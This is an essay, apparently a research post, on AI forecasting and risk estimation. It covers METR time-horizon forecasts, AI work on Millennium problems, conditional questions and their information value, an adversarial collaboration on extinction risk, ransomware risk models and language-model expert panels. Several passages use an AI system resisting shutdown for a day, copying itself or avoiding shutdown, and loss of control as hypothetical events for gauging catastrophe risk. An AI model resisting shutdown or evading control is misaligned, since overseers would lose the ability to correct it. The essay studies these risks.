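The second case is a forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times in five. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with almost eight months left in the year.

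It has very probably done so. METR published a new round of measurements on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task has been doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success, so they need converting:

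- In the spring, the longest 50% horizon (about 12 hours) was roughly eight times the longest 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a working week at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%.
- If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it had reached about 11 hours by November 20.

Both estimates are well above the forecasts. The higher one exceeds eight hours, which the median expert had given only an even chance of happening by 2030. The superforecasters had said 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas in the XPT the experts expected faster progress.

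The direction of the error is clearer than how LEAP will score the question. The November measurements use a larger set of tasks than the one the panel knew. Small changes in METR's statistics also matter at this range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a March correction that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% revision to the Mythos figure would be twice its gap from the experts' forecast. The record also depends on which models METR tests. In its spring list, METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks.

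Forecasters with good records elsewhere also made this kind of mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The longest 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November result of a working week is near the top of her range. The trend rule that beat most individuals in the XPT would have done worse than she did, because the trend had steepened.

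### Three forecasts about Millennium problems

ESPAI's 2023 estimate gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics within 27 years, by about 2050, but AI took three years. Before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, largely on their own.

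After the 88 hours, it is hard to argue that the task is infeasible in ESPAI's sense. If the task became feasible before anyone tried it, the forecast was even further off.

How far off the forecast was depends on how the respondents spread their probability over the years. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 27 years implies about an 8% chance of success by November 2026. LEAP's experts answered in 2025, after two more years of progress, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2040. Under the same assumption, that implies a 7 or 8% chance by November 2026. A quarter of those experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

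LEAP's question is harder to settle than the mathematics. The rules in Murphy and colleagues' paper require the Clay Mathematics Institute's report, the vote of five mathematicians, and testimony from people who used AI that it helped substantially. Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is no. The panel made forecasts for three deadlines, the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

In written testimony, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. His account also gives LEAP's five judges good reason to vote yes.

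The harder condition is the report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, a solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after its publication in a suitable outlet. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute responded to Alpöge's announcement. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), a formal check by computer is not enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

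If LEAP waits for a prize, the answer for 2027 is no, because a two-year wait counted from even the day of the announcement would end in November 2028. The answer for 2030 would depend on how quickly a journal publishes the proof. In the one precedent, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay institute announced the prize in 2010. If LEAP instead accepts any statement by the Clay institute that someone has found a solution, the answer for 2027 could be yes. LEAP told forecasters in its background text that Perelman had solved the conjecture in 2002, eight years before the prize, which favors this reading, but the rules do not specify it. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists both kinds of status, and in late November it listed the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically solved but still "active" for the Clay institute.

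The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a third standard, under which an AI system "operating independently" must settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

| Question | Forecast | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year | Even chance by about 2050 | Counts, unless Alpöge's guidance rules it out | Counts |
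| LEAP: the Clay institute reports a solution by AI or with its substantial help | 60% by 2040 | Depends on what counts as a report | Depends on what counts as a report |
| Metaculus: AI works independently and a journal publishes the result | Median of December 2035 | Probably doesn't count, because Alpöge guided Claude | Counts once a journal publishes it |

The Navier–Stokes result shows that a problem's exact wording can determine whether it counts as solved. The official wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses one. Scientific American reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts imagine it without the force, and that the method may not extend to that version. The Clay institute's rules refer to the official description, so the written version should decide the prize. Someone who had forecast what experts would accept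 as a solution could therefore be wrong about the prize.

### How much the outcomes test

Most of the AI forecasts that missed were too low. Forecasters underestimated results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad, Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro, as well as time horizons, company revenue and progress on the Millennium problems. They overestimated results on SWE-bench Verified and the level of public concern. Counting these as ten failures against two would be a mistake.

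One reason is that the outcomes share causes. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one of the AI Digest benchmarks tend to do well on the others, perhaps because a single underlying ability drives them all. This matters when comparing groups on the four AI outcomes in the XPT. Suppose an observer treats each group as one forecaster and the four outcomes as independent. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 2 in 1,000 for the domain experts. If the observer had trusted both groups equally beforehand, the odds would now be about 65 to 1 that the domain experts were the better guide to AI progress. But if each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the four carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds fall to roughly 5 to 1. Even after this crude correction, the odds favor the domain experts, but not by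 enough to justify ignoring the superforecasters.

A second reason is that the early results are a biased sample. When a question asks for the highest score by 2030, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in the first month, while one that is too high cannot be proved wrong until 2030. LEAP's first surprises were therefore bound to be underestimates. The same applies to the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, where forecasters gave dates or deadlines and an early success resolved the question. AI Digest's survey does not have this bias, because every question came due on the same day. Its median forecast was clearly too low on Cybench and OSWorld, barely too low on RE-Bench, almost exact on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which is a milder pattern of underestimation than LEAP's.

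Analysts should be careful about adjusting current forecasts to offset past errors, because the direction of error can change. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst predicted that the score would clearly pass 50% by December and thought 75% a reasonable forecast, but it ended at 40.7%. Seed questions also need everyone to answer at the same time, since the survey's late respondents had an advantage unrelated to skill.

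### From accuracy to views on risk

Testing forecasters on AI benchmarks is meant to show whose views on catastrophe deserve more trust. The best evidence on this so far, from the XPT, is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

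If accuracy is unrelated to people's risk estimates, performance weighting should leave the average about where it was. The difference between a weighted average and a plain one equals the covariance between the weights and the answers, divided by the average weight, and that covariance would be about zero. In practice, though, the Classical Model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people. The XPT's participants disagreed enormously about extinction, so the weighted figure could be very high or very low, depending on who happened to score best.

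A correlation near zero does not prove that skill on near-term questions is irrelevant to risk. Scores on 38 questions are partly luck, which makes real relationships look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. Even a clean test of benchmark forecasting would not settle whether the skill carries over to judging risk. Predicting next year's scores takes knowledge of trends and of what labs are working on, while judging whether people will keep control of AI also takes a view about institutions and about how systems behave when nobody can correct them. AI Digest's results suggest that skill at forecasting benchmarks does not carry over even to forecasting revenue, since the same people whose median was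 within a point on FrontierMath were wrong by almost half on revenue.

The seeds support more modest conclusions. Experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low, superforecasters' forecasts have been lower still on some of the same questions, and the median of many forecasts is a better guide than one person's. The seeds also show which quantities a panel forecasts badly, so readers can give less weight to its forecasts of similar quantities.

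No survey of AI risk appears to have weighted its panel by performance on seed questions. ESPAI gives each respondent equal weight in its averages, and the XPT and LEAP mostly report medians. The Forecasting Research Institute says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and seeing what they believe about other topics, which would be a first step toward such weighting. More of the XPT's questions come due in 2030, including US spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the number of deadly public health emergencies. Those answers will test forecasts made eight years earlier, and they cover enough subjects that one surprising year in AI could not decide them all.

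## Linking observable events to the chance of catastrophe

Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction, and accuracy on short-run questions has not yet shown whose estimate of the risk deserves more trust. But an analyst can still connect such an estimate to observable events, either by asking forecasters how much a nearer event would change their estimate or by splitting the path to a disaster into steps and asking about each one.

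### How far one answer would move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, sees a 20% chance that an AI system will resist a shutdown for a day by 2030, and would raise the 10% to 30% if that happened. An event that would raise a forecast if it happened should lower it at least slightly if it doesn't, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each case, must average to the present one. In this example, the forecaster's estimate must fall to 5% if no AI system resists a shutdown for a day by 2030 (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%).

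The value of information measures how far, on average, learning the answer would move the forecaster. The usual yardstick for a move from p to q is

K(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

the same measure of mismatch that the Classical Model applies to an expert's four bins. Here the move to 30% gives 0.154 and the move to 5% gives 0.017, so the average is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or 0.044. The most a forecaster could learn is the answer to the catastrophe question itself, which by the same formula is worth 0.325. The shutdown question therefore offers 14% of the maximum. The same forecaster might judge two other events like this:

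| Event | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Average move | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system resists shutdown for a day | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 14% |
| An AI system kills a million people | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.16 points | 0.5% |
| A benchmark score passes a threshold | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point | 0.2% |

A million deaths would raise this forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe the most, but the event seems so unlikely that a question about it is almost useless as a guide. The question still scores higher than the benchmark because the formula gives extra weight to large changes in the estimate.

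Once 2030 has passed, anyone can score the 20% forecast by checking whether the event happened. Nobody can score the 30% chance of catastrophe given the event, but if the event happens, we can check whether the forecaster moves to 30%.

### Questions written to be informative

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find questions that score well on this measure. In interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters rated all of them quickly, then spent about 20 minutes each on the most promising. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform.

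Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few people and questions that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

| Question | Origin | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people against everyone's intentions, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.3% |
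| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |

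The interview questions scored nine times higher than the platform questions, but both scores were low. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum, so the typical one would leave almost all of a forecaster's uncertainty in place. People also mostly pick platform questions because the answers matter in themselves, so the platforms had no reason to optimize for this measure.

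The ranking of individual questions is less reliable than the overall comparison. The 3.6% average for the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That forecast scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%.

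The same event can even raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others'. One question asked whether, in 2070, there would still be no AGI that passes tests of alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend). Assuming the answer was yes raised the experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by half on average but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. A conditional forecast reflects everything the respondent infers from the event, and the question's wording controls only some of those inferences.

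A separate group of 11 worried experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at 17%, expected to learn far more from later events. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while those resolving in 2030 averaged 0.6%. A government that needs a warning this decade would have to rely on the less informative questions.

Several events together could change people's estimates more. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-ranking events. On average, their estimate would rise more than tenfold if all four happened and fall by about 70% if none did. But their average estimate had already risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey in July 2023, mainly because two people changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues think recent news or the exercise itself may have caused this, so a list of four events does not capture everything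 that can change a forecaster's mind.

### Why two groups stayed far apart

A question can be informative to each of two people without bringing their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views.

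Before the discussion, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Afterward, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions the participants found would, on average, close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, or about 5% of it.

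Arithmetic explains some of this. Imagine a worried forecaster at 20% and a skeptic at 1%, who agree that some alarming event has a 40% chance of happening by 2030:

| | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the event happens (40%) | 35% | 2% | 33 points |
| If it doesn't (60%) | 10% | 0.3% | 9.7 points |
| Average of the two cases | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

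The skeptic doubles the estimate after the event, a larger relative change than the worried forecaster's, but the gap between them widens. The average gap across the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, stays the same. This holds for any event to which both people give the same probability, as long as the worried one stays the more worried. Two people can expect an answer to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

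The participants disagreed mainly about what would happen after very capable AI arrived, rather than about its arrival or the years to 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

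The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. This question changed the kind of harm as well as the deadline, so the closer forecasts don't establish that the groups mainly disagree about timing. The skeptics may have been thinking of low well-being rather than extinction. People may also give middling probabilities when a question covers a thousand years and several outcomes. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand years, and about the wider list by 2100, would separate these explanations.

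One of the strongest questions due by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them worry more, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and researchers can then check whether both groups' views changed as they said they would.

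### If AI speeds up AI research

METR and the institute later used conditional forecasts to find where the disagreement begins along a path from AI that can do AI research, through much faster progress, to upheaval in society. In a pilot survey, ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI research or in forecasting AI estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed before 2029.

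The survey measured progress by growth in effective compute, meaning how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using older methods. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power with methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The rate of progress would count as tripled if some two-year period brought as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

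| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended month-long projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | Over 18% | Below 0.5% |

If AI mastered month-long projects, the two groups would nearly agree about the speed of progress, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their views. A score above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly have changed anyone's views, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

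The experts and superforecasters disagree at the next link. Both groups raised their estimates of extreme events by similar proportions when told to assume that progress had tripled in speed, but estimates that started below 0.5% stayed small. The groups also interpreted the condition differently, with the experts generally taking a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and the superforecasters split. Effective compute can't be measured directly across very different models, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally good. The medians are also fragile, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers were several orders of magnitude apart. Still, the pilot suggests that the method is useful for finding the link where people disagree and writing more questions about it.

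### Splitting a harm into steps

Engineers estimate every link between observable events and a catastrophe. Reactor studies in the 1970s estimated the chance of a meltdown by listing the failures that would have to occur and combining their probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI and tries it on cyberattacks. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every necessary step, and the damage per successful attack. They first estimate each factor without AI, mostly from historical records, and then with AI.

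Here is a simplified version for ransomware, with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 | Police and security firms' reports, in part |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 | Records of detected attacks, which miss many failures |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | Trials on test networks |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 50% | 60% | Trials on test networks |
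| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 60% | Trials on test networks |
| Chance that the victim pays | 40% | 40% | Surveys of victims |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | Insurance claims and company accounts |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $65 million | National loss estimates, roughly |

No single factor grows by more than half, but the total more than triples.

The method's main attraction is that almost every factor is observable in principle, but in practice the records are patchy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 specialists that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage and that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. The factors for attacks without AI will also get harder to estimate, because soon few attackers will be working without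 it.

The modelers ask experts for estimates and tie them to benchmark scores. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask how likely a criminal group is to complete a given step if it has an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts answer under the IDEA protocol, and the modelers draw a line through the answers to get an estimate for any score. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst looks up its score, reads off each factor and recalculates the damage, without consulting the experts again.

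However, the line ends at the hardest task. The top score on Cybench, one of the benchmarks behind the cyber models, had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the leading AI models may soon be more capable than any the experts considered.

### How errors build up

Small disagreements about the probability of each step can multiply into a large disagreement about the total. In an earlier study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and the panels' averages typically differed by 16.6 percentage points. If one panel said 40%, for example, the other might have said 57%, about 1.4 times as much. If two panels differed by that ratio in the same direction on all four probabilities in the ransomware example, their totals would differ by a factor of 1.4⁴, or nearly four. If each difference were equally likely to go in either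 direction, independently of the others, some would cancel and the totals would typically differ by a factor of about 1.4², or two.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of ways to estimate the risk of human extinction, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn against multiplying all the low ends of the ranges together and all the high ends together, because several extremes rarely coincide and the result exaggerates the uncertainty. But they also describe a case in which even a short chain gave unreliable estimates. Two groups of scientists estimated the risk of a pandemic from influenza experiments using the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and the safety measures then fail. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

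Errors in AI risk models probably don't cancel well, because an expert who overrates AI's help with one step is likely to overrate it with the next. Murray and colleagues allow for this by running the whole calculation with one expert's answers at a time and then pooling the results. They do not allow for links between the factors themselves, although they note that more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it takes a lot of work, because ten factors have 45 pairs and somebody would have to estimate how each pair moves together.

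Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the risk when a few rare events cause most of the damage. This limit is more serious for anyone interested in catastrophe, and they recommend modeling rare events separately. Extending the method from ransomware to loss of control would be harder still, because the method starts from a record of events without AI, which doesn't exist for loss of control, and requires someone to list the steps in advance.

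### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In an online exchange with one of the modelers, a critic of the cyber models argued that because the steps are so uncertain, it would be better to ask security experts who knew what a particular AI model could do to estimate the total yearly damage. The critic thought their estimate would be better than one made by multiplying narrow guesses together, because they would allow for things the multiplication leaves out, such as criminals flocking to a profitable kind of attack and companies tightening their defenses after heavy losses.

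The modeler replied that the experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. Experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack. A model with explicit steps also shows which steps hold attackers back, and therefore where defenders should spend money.

The critic found the agreement suspicious, arguing that experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with how the model combines the steps. Publishing the model's output as the experts' view would then hide that disagreement. The modeler accepted that the gain from asking easier questions might be lost when the answers are multiplied, and said the team would like to collect estimates of both the steps and the total but had lacked the time and money.

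For cyberattacks, later events could settle the argument. An analyst could collect both estimates for the coming year and compare them with the recorded losses, even if the records are rough. If the broad estimates came closer year after year, the product must be leaving out something important. Murray and colleagues similarly say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no rise was visible, that would be strong evidence against the model. Nobody can run this check on a model of extinction, so the best available evidence for one would be that the same method had worked on smaller harms.

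### Language models as stand-in experts

Asking people about every step is slow. According to Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and such people are rare. So several teams have tried asking language models instead.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, set up panels of five copies of one model, each with a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. For comparisons with human studies, the copies also revised their answers after reading an anonymous summary of the others'. In simpler tests against known answers, the panel saw other AI agents' scores on a hacking benchmark and estimated the score of an agent that the researchers had left out. These tests work like seed questions, but with a model as the forecaster.

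The panels' estimated scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 across three benchmarks, and the average error was about five points. The correlation collapsed when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, so the panels were using what they knew about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

The panelists' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Assigning one model five roles is also not equivalent to consulting five experts. In one comparison, copies of the same model in different roles started 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. Different models in the same role started 4.8 points apart and were still 4.4 apart afterward. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is should compare different models' first answers and ignore agreement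 between copies of one model.

On questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the model panels with people. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimate was 5 points from that of one of the two human panels, much closer than the human panels were to each other. The models' estimates differed more from people's on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on distant dates. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level in 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

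One disagreement between the human experts and the machine panelists came from a question's wording. The ransomware briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the machine panelists started from the product of these figures, $165,000, while the human experts had estimated how much a paying victim hands over. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. This suggests that language models could cheaply find ambiguous questions before human experts see them, even where nobody trusts the models' estimates.

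The evidence covers only the part of the chain that was already observable. Predicting a benchmark score from other benchmark scores is very different from predicting what criminals will do with the model, and the human panels don't establish the right answer to that second question either.

### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts object to asking for a probability at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single number mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6. Only two faces definitely have no star, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents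 the three faces you have not seen.

Lohn applies this to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, using their starting medians. An expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. The groups could then share exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
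|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, they would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn does not say they thought this, since nobody asked them. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

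Combining several experts is where the method runs into difficulty. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% stand for, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses when experts conflict:

| The remainder stands for | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
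| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The experts can say what the remainder stands for, so it is worth asking them. But the analyst still has to choose the rule, and when the remainder is treated as certainty, that choice changes plausibility from 4.2% to 32%. Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources, although people who study AI risk have mostly read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming and offers a different rule for experts who share their evidence.

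The ranges are also hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives some benchmark result next year a belief of 30% and a plausibility of 90%. Whether or not the result occurs, the forecaster can say that the range allowed for it, and a wider range would have been even safer. A single probability of 75% would get a Brier score of 0.06 if the result occurs and 0.56 if it doesn't. Lohn replies that the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to be accurate. That is reasonable for extinction, where no score is possible anyway, but for questions that will resolve it would mean giving up a way to score forecasts.

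Conditional forecasts can express ignorance and still be scored. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of the shutdown failure at 20%. The first would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 30% if the failure happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, while the second would move only to 11% or 9.75%. The first is admitting to knowing much less, and after 2030 anyone can check whether that person's estimate moved.
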